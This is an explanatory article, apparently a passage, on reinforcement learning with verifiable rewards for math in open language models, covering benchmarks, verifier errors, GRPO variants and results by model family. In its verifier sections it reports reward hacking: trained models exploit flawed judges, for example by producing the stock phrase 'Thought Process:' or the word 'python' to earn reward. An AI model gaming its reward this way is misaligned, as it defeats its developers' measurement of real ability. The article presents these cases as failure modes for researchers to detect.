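# Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on math benchmarks: results for open language models

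## The models, the benchmarks and the scores

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and a separate program, the verifier, extracts the final answer from each one and compares it with the known answer. The reward is usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and training makes solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. For example, the answer to "A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells three quarters of the rolls. How many are left?" is 24. A response that ends in 72, the number sold, gets 0 even if all its arithmetic is right. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a response that reaches 24 through two errors that cancel out still gets 1.

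Math suits RLVR because problems with known answers are plentiful and checking an answer takes little computation. Much of the public evidence comes from open models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights) anyone can download. RLVR has raised their scores on math tests, sometimes by tens of points. It is less clear whether the higher scores reflect better reasoning, and judging that requires some knowledge of how the models are made and what the tests measure.

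### From raw text to reinforcement learning

Training begins with pre-training, in which the model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books and code, and learns to predict each next token. The result is called a base model. Many developers then add mid-training, which continues this training on a smaller and more carefully chosen body of text, typically billions of tokens with a large share of mathematics and code. The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to reproduce good responses to prompts, written by people or stronger models. Some developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses, one better and one worse. Reinforcement learning is usually the last stage. The model learns from its own scored attempts, without being given responses to copy.

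*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an early project, reports a score after nearly every training stage. The project started with a 7-billion-parameter code model that solved 12.5% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition questions. Training on another 500 billion tokens, 56% of them from mathematical web pages, raised the score to 36.2%. This stage is now called mid-training. Supervised fine-tuning then raised the score to 46.8%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 51.7%. Reinforcement learning therefore contributed about 5 of the 39 points gained. Each stage's share of the gain varies widely between projects, but the final score always depends on every earlier stage.

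A base model continues text. Given a question, it may answer, write more questions of the same kind, or answer correctly and then keep writing. An instruct model, which has been fine-tuned on instructions and conversation, answers and stops. A base model can therefore lose marks for presentation on problems it can solve. The two types can also behave alike. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied zero RL, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model without supervised fine-tuning first. They found that the Qwen2.5 base models already followed instructions and checked their own work, which they attributed to the large amount of synthetic (machine-written) text in the models' pre-training.

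### The open families and their data

"Open" usually refers only to a model's weights. Unless the training data is also released, outsiders cannot search it for test problems the model may have read. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) reports that, as of 20 November 2024, none of the top 50 models on ChatBotArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, had released its post-training data. GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese model of 2026, has a permissive licence for its weights, but its developer has also not disclosed the training data, according to the article *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*.

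Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters (8B, 70B and 405B). Llama 3.2 followed in September and added 1B and 3B text models, which are small enough for experiments that use little compute. Meta described the pre-training text in broad categories but did not release it.

Alibaba's Qwen models are the most common subjects in this research. Qwen2.5 ranges from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Qwen2.5-Math is a version trained further on a large amount of mathematical data, much of it synthetic. Qwen3, the next generation, was released in April 2025 and pre-trained on about twice as many tokens as Qwen2.5. Alibaba has not published the training data for any of the three, which is awkward because so many conclusions about RLVR rest on these models.

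The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI releases OLMo's pre-training and later training data, its code and its intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), so researchers can search the text the model was trained on. The French company Mistral publishes its models' weights but says very little about their training data. The two Mistral base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* are a 7B from 2023 and a much stronger 24B from 2025. IBM has documented many of the data sources for its Granite models but has not released the assembled corpus.

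Nemotron-H is a 2025 NVIDIA model family that replaces most of the attention layers of a standard language model with Mamba layers, which need less computation on long texts. NVIDIA describes Nemotron as a whole as having open weights, training data and recipes, though the completeness of the published data varies by release.

### The benchmarks

Six tests recur in this literature. The last two columns of the table give a rough guide to their difficulty, using scores that Zeng and colleagues measured on two base models before any reinforcement learning.

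| Benchmark | Test problems | Origin | Llama-3.1-8B base | Qwen2.5-32B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,319 | Grade-school word problems | 39.7 | 92.9 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | US high-school competitions | 13.6 | 68.6 |
| AMC23 | 40 | American Mathematics Competitions, 2023 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| OlympiadBench | about 675 in the usual subset | Olympiad-level contests | 3.1 | 31.1 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | University science and math courses | 4.8 | 27.9 |
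| AIME 2024 | 30 | US invitational exam | 0.2 | 4.5 |

OpenAI released GSM8K in 2021. Its problems take two to eight steps of ordinary arithmetic. MATH, from the same year, has 12,500 competition problems in seven subjects, graded from level 1 to level 5. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 problems from the MATH test set that OpenAI researchers set aside in 2023. Others adopted it because it takes less compute to run. GSM8K and MATH both include training sets, which are a common source of problems for RLVR. A model that trains on the MATH training set and then improves on MATH-500 has improved on problems of the same kind, from the same source.

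AMC23 consists of questions from a multiple-choice contest, with the answer options removed. Minerva Math, which some papers list as OCW Courses, comes from MIT's online course materials. It covers physics and chemistry as well as mathematics, so it requires some knowledge that competition problems do not. The full OlympiadBench contains more than 8,000 problems in mathematics and physics, in English and Chinese, some with diagrams. RLVR studies generally use only its English, text-only mathematics problems with a checkable final answer.

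The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has become the most prominent test. Students qualify through the AMC and then get three hours for 15 problems. Two papers a year provide 30 new problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. UK Government BEIS's *AIME 2026* explains that a scorer needs only to strip the formatting around the final number and compare it with the reference. New problems each year are also useful because a model that finished training before the exam cannot have read them.

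The drawback of AIME and AMC23 is that they have few problems. Each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and each AMC23 problem 2.5, so Llama's AMC23 score of 2.5 in the table represents one correct answer.

### Pass@1, avg@k and pass@k

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct. Running the test once takes the least compute and gives a tolerable estimate with 1,319 problems, but a poor one with 30. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 40.0 on AIME 2024 in a single run, or 12 problems out of 30. When Zeng and colleagues sampled 32 answers per problem with the same settings, the average score was 24.0, or about seven problems. This average, called avg@32 (avg@k for k answers per problem), estimates pass@1 with much less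 random variation than a single run.

Pass@k asks for less: the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct. The obvious procedure is to draw k answers and look, but that is noisy. The standard one, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2021 for testing programming models, draws a larger number n, counts the correct ones, c, and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. Suppose that a model gives four answers to a problem and one is right, so n = 4 and c = 1, and we want pass@2. Four answers form six pairs. Three of those pairs avoid the correct answer, so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/n, here 0.25. The benchmark's score is the average over all its problems. A tempting shortcut is to treat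 0.25 as the true success rate and calculate 1 − 0.75², which gives 0.44; on average that method comes out too low.

Two models can have the same pass@1 but very different pass@k scores. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@8 of 0.5. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 0.5, but its pass@8 is above 0.99. Real models fall between these extremes. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) reports that a variant of RLVR reached an avg@8 of 0.40 and a pass@8 of 0.63 on AIME 2025. The model solved an average of 12 of the 30 problems per attempt, and solved about 19 at least once in eight attempts.

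Pass@k overstates practical usefulness, because a user who does not know the answer cannot simply pick out the correct attempt. Researchers use it to interpret the effect of training. If training raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large k, the model has probably become more consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. Shao and colleagues found this pattern on GSM8K and MATH, and people have disagreed since then about how general it is.

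### Where the method came from

Researchers used answer checking in training well before the term RLVR existed. Yuan and colleagues described rejection sampling fine-tuning in 2023. In this method, a fine-tuned model writes many solutions, a program discards those with wrong answers, and the model trains on the rest. All the solutions come from the initial fine-tuned model. Shao and colleagues found that sampling from the current model instead gave clearly better results late in training.

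*DeepSeekMath*, published in February 2024, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind most of the later work. GRPO scores each solution against the others drawn for the same problem, making good solutions more likely and poor ones less likely. It beat both forms of rejection sampling in the paper's tests. However, the reward came from a second neural network, which had learned to grade solutions from examples labelled by checking their answers. The method was therefore not quite RLVR, since the check affected training only indirectly.

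Lambert and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, removed the learned reward model and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in November 2024. They built their Tülu 3 models on the Llama 3.1 base models, with RLVR as the final stage after supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. The training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, along with instructions that a program can check were followed. The 405B model scored 63.4 on MATH after fine-tuning, 59.9 after preference tuning and 67.3 after RLVR.

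At that point RLVR was used as a final training step. That changed in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek had applied rule-based rewards directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, and the model began to write long chains of thought (the written reasoning before an answer) without any examples to imitate. In some passages it went back and corrected itself. Smaller groups soon tried to reproduce the result, mostly on Qwen2.5. Zeng and colleagues extended the work to ten base models from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families, with only about 8,000 training problems for each and a reward of 1 or 0.

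### Current scores on the AIME

The models in these studies are far from the frontier. GLM-5.2, with 753 billion parameters, scored 99.2 on AIME 2026, according to its June 2026 model card, *GLM-5.2-FP8*. That is about one wrong answer in every four attempts at the full set of 30 problems. The same card lists 94.6 for another open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and 98.3 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. In late November, 99.2 was still the top score on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026*, a page that collects published scores, followed by two more open models, Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 97.7 and SK Telecom's A.X K2 at 97.1. Vals AI, the testing company that publishes *AIME* (2026), has stopped running the exam on new models because there is little room left to measure improvement.

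The low scores in the research literature are due only partly to small model size and much more to training. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.3 on AIME 2026, averaged over 64 attempts per problem, for a model of 3 billion parameters built on a Qwen2.5 base model for code. The paper's comparison table lists the 4B Qwen3 thinking model at 79.0 and the 7B Olmo 3 at 69.1. The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B averaged 15.6 on AIME 2024 after the zero RL of Zeng and colleagues. The exams are from different years, but that could hardly account for such a large gap.

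VibeThinker-3B first learned from solutions written by stronger models. It then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science, a round of training on its own best solutions, and more reinforcement learning on instructions. Combining these stages is a reasonable way to pursue a high score, but nobody can determine from the final 94.3 how much the verifiable rewards contributed. A weaker model with a simpler training history is more useful for measuring that contribution, because a researcher can apply only RLVR to a public base checkpoint and repeat the experiment with a different reward or set of problems.

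## Setting the reward and updating the model

Each step of RLVR starts with a batch of problems. The model generates a group of answers to each problem, and the verifier scores them. The training program turns the scores into advantages, which determine how much more or less likely each answer should become. It then adjusts the model's weights and starts again with new problems. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) drew 512 problems per step and sampled 16 answers to each in *DAPO*, a much-copied recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University. They used the resulting 8,192 answers, each up to 20,480 tokens long, for 16 weight updates before sampling again.

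### Extracting and checking the answer

A verifier has to find the final answer before it can check it. Many prompts include an instruction to put the answer in a box with a LaTeX command, and the verifier reads what is inside. For GSM8K, Lambert and colleagues took the last number in the response. According to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, the choice of extraction method alone can shift a MATH score by up to 10 points.

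The verifier next compares the model's answer with the reference answer. If the reference is 1/2, the model may write 0.5, 2/4, or "1/2" followed by a full stop. A typical verifier strips the formatting and then tries several tests in turn. It compares the two strings character by character, then their numerical values to within a small tolerance, and finally uses computer algebra software to check whether the two expressions are equal. Radicals such as √8 and 2√2 fail the string test but pass the numerical one, since both are about 2.828. The inequality x > 3 and the interval (3, ∞) describe the same numbers, but neither is a number, so the verifier needs a rule written for that case. Some matches also depend on context, such as 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle if the first is in radians.

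In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning and tested four common verifier configurations on them. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Most of the failures had little to do with mathematics. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures under the default settings of Math-Verify, a popular library from Hugging Face, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. The same settings rejected 37.5% of rewritten sets but only 0.2% of rewritten square roots. An older string-based verifier from the DeepSeekMath project rejected 35.1% of the square roots and 25.4% of one group of rewritten fractions.

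One verifier also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. For example, it marked 10,001 as correct when the answer was 10,000. Xin found that it accepted every whole number that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more, and none when the correct answer was smaller. AIME answers don't exceed 999, so this error doesn't affect them, but it can affect other training sets.

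### Error rates on real answers

Those percentages are not the error rates of a training run, because models produce some of Xin's rewrites more often than others. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based verifiers on answers that models had written to problems from four RLVR training sets. More than 99% of the answers the verifiers accepted were correct. However, they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on Skywork-OR1, one of the more difficult sets. They also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers.

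*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger number, 38.5%, which is the share of rejected responses that were correct, out of 226,000 rejections. The paper's abstract incorrectly presents it as a share of all responses. The two results are compatible. Suppose a model solves 80 problems out of 100 and the verifier rejects 14% of the correct answers. The verifier then rejects about 11 correct answers and the 20 wrong ones, so about 36% of the rejected answers are correct. The most common causes of wrongful rejections in the TinyV data were ordinary words in an answer, formatting, and differences of notation such as intervals versus inequalities.

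Language models can handle many of these cases. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses human-labelled answers, half of them correct, so guessing would score 50%. Math-Verify judged 85.6% of numerical answers and 75.6% of algebraic expressions correctly, compared with 98.0% and 94.8% for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b.

A model can check the answers instead, but training can expose weaknesses in a judge that a fixed test does not. The model being trained produces millions of answers, and if the judge wrongly accepts some odd pattern, training makes that pattern more common. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, 94% of the outputs became the stock opening "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct. Huang and colleagues used a small model to recheck only the answers that the rules had rejected, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's best average over six benchmarks from 55.0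 to 57.3. When they fine-tuned judges for verification, some scored better on the fixed test but were easier to fool during training.

The type of verifier error therefore matters more than the overall error rate. In one experiment in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed. In another experiment, on simple arithmetic tasks, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A strict rule-based verifier that rejects some correct answers is usually safer, because triggering that error earns the model no reward.

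Yu and colleagues avoided much of the problem by having a language model rewrite the questions so that every answer was a whole number. For example, one original answer was 11 − 2√6. The rewritten question gives the form of the answer as k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19. A verifier can check 19 very reliably, but the question now reveals what the original answer looks like.

### Tülu 3's objective

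Once the answers have scores, the training program needs an objective, a quantity for the weight updates to increase. Lambert and colleagues used the average, over problems x and sampled answers y, of

v(x, y) − β · KL

Here v is 10 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. They chose 10 after pilot experiments and did not tune it further.

The second term is the KL penalty, which compares the model in training with a frozen copy from the start of the run. For each sampled answer, the program takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for that answer. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence is the average of these logarithms, and the coefficient β sets the weight of the penalty. The final 8B model used a β of 0.05, which makes the penalty fairly weak. A 400-token answer would have to become about 1.65 times as likely per token before the penalty cancelled the reward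 of 10.

The penalty comes from earlier work with learned reward models, which are reliable only on text similar to their training data. A program that compares numbers does not have that weakness, but the penalty can still protect the model's other abilities. Lambert and colleagues found that runs that moved further from the starting model usually had lower average scores across all tests.

They optimized the objective with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm from 2017. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward from each point in a partly written answer. The advantage A of a token is then an estimate of how much better the outcome was than predicted. For each token, PPO maximizes

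min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where r is the token's probability under the model being updated, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. Before the first update r is 1. If A is positive, increasing r increases the objective, but only up to 1 + ε. If A is negative, lowering r helps only down to 1 − ε. With the usual ε of 0.2, the incentive to change a token's probability disappears after a change of 20%. This is clipping. It is there because the answers came from a slightly older model, and they become a poor guide once the new model differs too much.

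### GRPO and a worked example

The value model takes a lot of memory and computation, and its quality affects the result. Lambert and colleagues got their best GSM8K scores by starting it from a trained reward model. GRPO dispenses with it by comparing each answer with the others in its group. Its objective, averaged over problems, is

(1/G) Σᵢ (1/|oᵢ|) Σₜ [ min( rᵢₜ · Aᵢ, clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ ) − β · KL ]

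The expression in square brackets is PPO's clipped term for token t of answer i, minus the KL penalty. The inner sum adds up the tokens of one answer, and 1/|oᵢ| divides by the answer's length in tokens. The outer sum and 1/G average over the G answers in the group. The advantage is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The advantages add up to zero, so the two correct answers together have as much weight in the update as the six wrong ones, with the opposite sign.

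Multiplying all the rewards by 10 would change nothing here, because the mean and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor. Yu and colleagues used +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which also gives +1.73 and −0.58.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if a correct answer contains a bad step, the update makes that step more likely too. *GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) tries to correct this by giving more weight to the tokens that most affect the final answer, and reports an average gain of 3.6 points over GRPO across five models.

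If all eight answers are wrong, or all eight are correct, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the problem, although sampling the answers took just as much computation. If the verifier wrongly rejects one of the two correct answers above, that answer gets an advantage of −0.38, and training makes a good solution less likely. If it rejects both, the model learns nothing from the whole group. In the TinyV experiments, Xu and colleagues found that early in training the verifier found no correct answer for about 50% of the problems. According to language-model judges, the true figure was 35%.

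### Biases from length and difficulty

GRPO divides each answer's loss by the answer's length, and its advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) showed that each division distorts training.

If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −0.58, and one is 200 tokens long and the other 1,000, dividing by length gives each token of the short answer a penalty of 0.0029 and each token of the long one a penalty of 0.00058. Longer wrong answers are therefore penalized less per token, so the model's wrong answers will probably keep getting longer. Among correct answers, short ones get a larger boost per token.

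DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model. Its answers grew steadily longer during training, and many researchers took this as a sign that the model was learning to reflect on its work. Liu and colleagues argued that part of the growth could come from GRPO's formula, which divides by answer length. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with GRPO, answers kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. They found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective does not include it.

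The size of the effect depends on the model. *R²PO* (2026) reports that 100 steps of GRPO lengthened wrong answers from 281 to 295 tokens while correct ones stayed at 212, but it tested only 100 GSM8K problems. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports unstable training on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose wrong answers were much longer than its correct ones. The same method was stable on a 1.5B model that had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions and whose answers to a given problem varied less in length.

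Dividing by the standard deviation changes the balance between problems. The standard deviation is 0.5 when four of eight answers are correct and 0.33 when one is, so the division enlarges the advantages more for very hard or very easy problems. The problem with four correct answers still has more influence in total. The sizes of its eight advantages add up to 8.0, compared with 5.3 for the problem with one correct answer. Without the division, the totals would be 4.0 and 1.75. The division therefore raises the harder problem's influence from 44% to 66% of the other problem's.

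This weighting is less obviously harmful. Extra weight on hard problems might be useful, although problems that the model nearly always solves get the same extra weight. Liu and colleagues object that training no longer maximizes the average reward, which was its stated aim.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, which gives +0.75 and −0.25 in the worked example, and the program divides the sum over tokens by a fixed constant, such as the maximum answer length. In their tests, this made wrong answers substantially shorter but did not make the model noticeably more accurate, so it mainly saves computation.

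### The DAPO corrections

When Yu and colleagues first trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model with GRPO, it scored only 30 on AIME 2024, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for the same base model. They then made several changes, including dropping the KL penalty. They argued that a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point.

The usual practice was to score answers as wrong if they reached the maximum length before finishing, even though some contained sound reasoning. Yu and colleagues found that leaving all such unfinished answers out of the update made training more stable. They later added a gradual penalty, which starts at 16,384 tokens and reaches −1 at 20,480. A correct answer of 18,432 tokens, halfway between the two, gets a reward of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

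They also loosened one side of the clipping. With ε at 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the incentive runs out, but a token at 0.9 has no effective limit, because 1.08 is more than certainty. Clipping therefore holds back unusual choices more than common ones, and the model's answers soon became nearly identical. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 kept them more varied. The lower limit stayed at 0.8, since loosening it could drive some tokens' probabilities to zero. (Clipping also matters in the experiments with random rewards.)

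DAPO gives every token in a group of answers the same weight instead of averaging the loss within each answer first, so tokens in long answers count as much as tokens in short ones. It also uses dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full. This requires generating more answers per step, but the model reached the same score in fewer steps.

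| Configuration (each row adds to the one above) | AIME 2024, avg@32 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| Leave out truncated answers | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalize excessive length gradually | 41 |
| Weight all tokens equally | 42 |
| Replace all-correct and all-wrong groups | 50 |

The last change appears to matter most, but Yu and colleagues added the changes in only one order, and the last one might have had a smaller effect without the others. Weighting tokens equally added only one point but also made training steadier. DAPO keeps the division by the standard deviation, so it corrects only one of the two biases that Liu and colleagues identified.

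### What recent recipes keep

Later projects choose from both lists. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long answers, uses DAPO's dynamic sampling, equal token weights and removal of the KL penalty. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on all four of DAPO's named techniques. Pala and colleagues subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO, and leave out the KL penalty, but they still divide by answer length. *MInTRL* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts only the mean. It filters out overly easy problems before training, which serves much the same purpose as dynamic sampling.

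Most of these few papers drop the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, and many avoid groups of answers that give no training signal. They disagree on whether to divide by the standard deviation of the rewards. Some still divide by length, despite the evidence against it, so a reader comparing two "GRPO" results should check which formula each project used. Zeng and colleagues, for example, call their algorithm simply GRPO, but they weighted tokens equally while keeping the KL penalty.

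Researchers have not settled how to treat truncated answers either. Lambert and colleagues gave a reward of −10 to any response that did not end properly, instead of leaving it out of training. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that leaving such answers out helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long.

### Two additions that made the reward worse

Rewards for correct final answers are commonly combined with a penalty for bad formatting, but this can harm training. Zeng and colleagues tested a reward of −1 for any response that did not put its answer in the required box. Llama-3.1-8B's responses quickly grew longer with no gain in accuracy, and training then collapsed. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already follow the format, did well at first, but later its accuracy fell and its chains of thought became much shorter.

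GRPO's arithmetic may explain why a penalty for unboxed answers hurts a weak base model. Suppose an unboxed answer gets −1 and a boxed wrong answer gets 0. If six of eight answers are unboxed, including two correct ones, and the two boxed answers are wrong, the boxed wrong answers get advantages of +1.73 and the correct unboxed answers get −0.58. The model then learns to box its answers at the expense of solving problems. Zeng and colleagues therefore rewarded only correctness and gave the weaker models simpler prompts. The later decline of Qwen2.5-7B is harder to explain, since it rarely broke the formatting rule to begin with.

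Lambert and colleagues tried adding the score from an existing reward model, trained on general preferences, to the verifiable reward, which might have helped to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. They compared the two versions on GSM8K with six settings of the KL penalty. The verifiable reward alone did better, and the combined reward gave noisier results, especially in the average over all their tests. They tested only one reward model and one training set, so other combinations might still help.

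### Signs of a failing run

A rising training reward does not prove that a run is going well. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often had little connection with accuracy on held-out problems. The reward can also rise because the model has found a flaw in the verifier. Huang and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-4o grade the same answers separately. Gupta and Joshi report that the scores from one of Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned judges diverged from GPT-4o's at around step 450. Lambert and colleagues saved the model every 40 to 100 steps and kept the version that did best on their development tests, which limits the damage if a run deteriorates later.

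Another useful measurement is entropy, which describes how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If entropy falls quickly, the answers in a group become nearly identical, leaving few differences to compare. If it is too high, the model tends to produce gibberish and repeat itself. Yu and colleagues got their best results when entropy rose slowly.

Zeng and colleagues tracked the share of responses cut off at the length limit, which they call the clip ratio (unrelated to clipping in PPO). It stayed below 5% for most of their models but was high for the old Mistral 7B, whose responses contained incoherent text in a mixture of languages. A rise in average length could have been mistaken for healthy growth, because repetitive text that runs to the limit raises the average just as careful reasoning does. They therefore also measured the average length of only the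 responses that ended on their own.

The clearest warning sign is that responses get longer without becoming more accurate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when that happens. Changing the formula will not always fix the problem. Mistral 7B showed the same pattern when Zeng and colleagues trained it on the hardest MATH problems, because it almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

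## Choosing a starting model: results by family

The gain from RLVR depends heavily on the starting model. The table below gives scores before and after reinforcement learning with correct rewards. It covers the Tülu 3 models, the ten base models that Zeng and colleagues trained, and three newer projects. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of 7B and 32B models from the Allen Institute for AI. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with training on human preferences. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) tests several alternatives to the usual reward of 1 or 0, with ordinary RLVR as the baseline.

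| Model | Starting point | Project | GSM8K | MATH or MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | preference-tuned | Lambert and colleagues | 84.3 → 87.6 | 42.0 → 43.7 | – |
| Llama-3.1-70B | preference-tuned | Lambert and colleagues | 93.5 → 93.5 | 62.3 → 63.0 | – |
| Llama-3.1-405B | preference-tuned | Lambert and colleagues | 94.2 → 95.5 | 59.9 → 67.3 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 39.7 → 79.2 | 13.6 → 23.0 | 0.2 → 0.2 |
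| Llama-3.2-3B | instruct | Yin and colleagues | – | 43.6 → 46.8 | 2.8 → 3.5 (2024–26) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | instruct | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | – | 17.1 → 42.7 | – |
| Mistral-7B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 21.2 → 75.0 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 0.0 → 0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 78.6 → 92.0 | 43.6 → 70.6 | 0.5 → 13.1 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 28.4 → 78.5 | 19.4 → 39.6 | 0.0 → 0.6 |
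| Olmo 3 7B Think | preference-tuned | Ettinger and colleagues | – | 92.4 → 95.1 | 74.6 → 71.6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 36.7 → 49.5 | 15.8 → 34.4 | 0.3 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 55.7 → 74.4 | 29.6 → 59.0 | 0.1 → 4.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 88.2 → 91.7 | 64.6 → 78.2 | 0.3 → 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 65.5 → 90.2 | 63.6 → 80.2 | 8.6 → 24.0 |
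| Qwen2.5-14B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 91.6 → 94.4 | 65.4 → 80.2 | 3.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | base | Zeng and colleagues | 92.9 → 95.9 | 68.6 → 82.4 | 4.5 → 27.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | instruct | Kwiatkowski and colleagues | – | 21.2 → 55.9 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | base | Yin and colleagues | – | 71.6 → 79.8 | 7.7 → 14.3 (2024–26) |

The AIME scores are averages over 32 answers per problem, and Yin and colleagues also averaged over three years of exams. The projects used different prompts and different versions of the MATH test, so changes within a row are more reliable than comparisons between projects.

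### RLVR as the last stage: Tülu 3

Lambert and colleagues applied RLVR to Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning and preference-tuning it, and RLVR added little. For the 8B model, RLVR raised the GSM8K score from 84.3 to 87.6 and the MATH score from 42.0 to 43.7. Preference tuning had already raised MATH from 31.5 to 42.0. For the 70B model, GSM8K stayed at 93.5 and MATH rose by 0.7 points.

The 70B run is weak evidence about what RLVR can do for a large model, because the training hardly changed the model. Lambert and colleagues used a low learning rate and a KL penalty (β = 0.7), and the divergence from the starting model stayed well below 1 throughout. When they had tried a higher learning rate, the divergence rose sharply and the average score dropped. GSM8K scores also had little room to improve.

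The 405B model gained much more on MATH, 7.4 points, but about half of that only recovered what it had lost during preference tuning. For this run, Lambert and colleagues trained on MATH problems alone because the model was already close to the ceiling on GSM8K and the instruction-following prompts had not helped much in early runs. The MATH score rose by more than 5 points in the first 25 steps and was still rising at step 75, when they stopped for lack of compute.

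Lambert and colleagues chose the final 8B checkpoint for its scores on MATH and on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, which makes the gains on those two tests look slightly better than they are. DeepMind Mathematics, a set of school-level problems that they didn't use during development, is a better check. RLVR raised the 8B model's score there from 33.0 to 35.4, so the small gain on MATH seems to be real. Preference tuning had added only 0.7 points on this test, compared with 10.5 on MATH. Lambert and colleagues suspect a formatting problem. The models had learned to write answers in LaTeX, as MATH requires, and did the same on DeepMind Mathematics, where it sometimes interfered with the reasoning and the answer extraction.

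Outside math, the changes were mostly small. Half of the training prompts for the 8B and 70B models were instructions with checkable constraints, and IFEval rose from 81.1 to 82.4 at 8B. The average of six safety tests fell from 87.2 to 85.5 at 8B and from 89.0 to 88.3 at 70B, but rose from 85.5 to 86.7 at 405B. Preference tuning had already lowered the 8B model's safety score by 5.9 points. At 8B, general knowledge and truthfulness scores fell by about a point or less, and the average over all the development tests rose by 0.4 points.

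### Zero RL on ten base models

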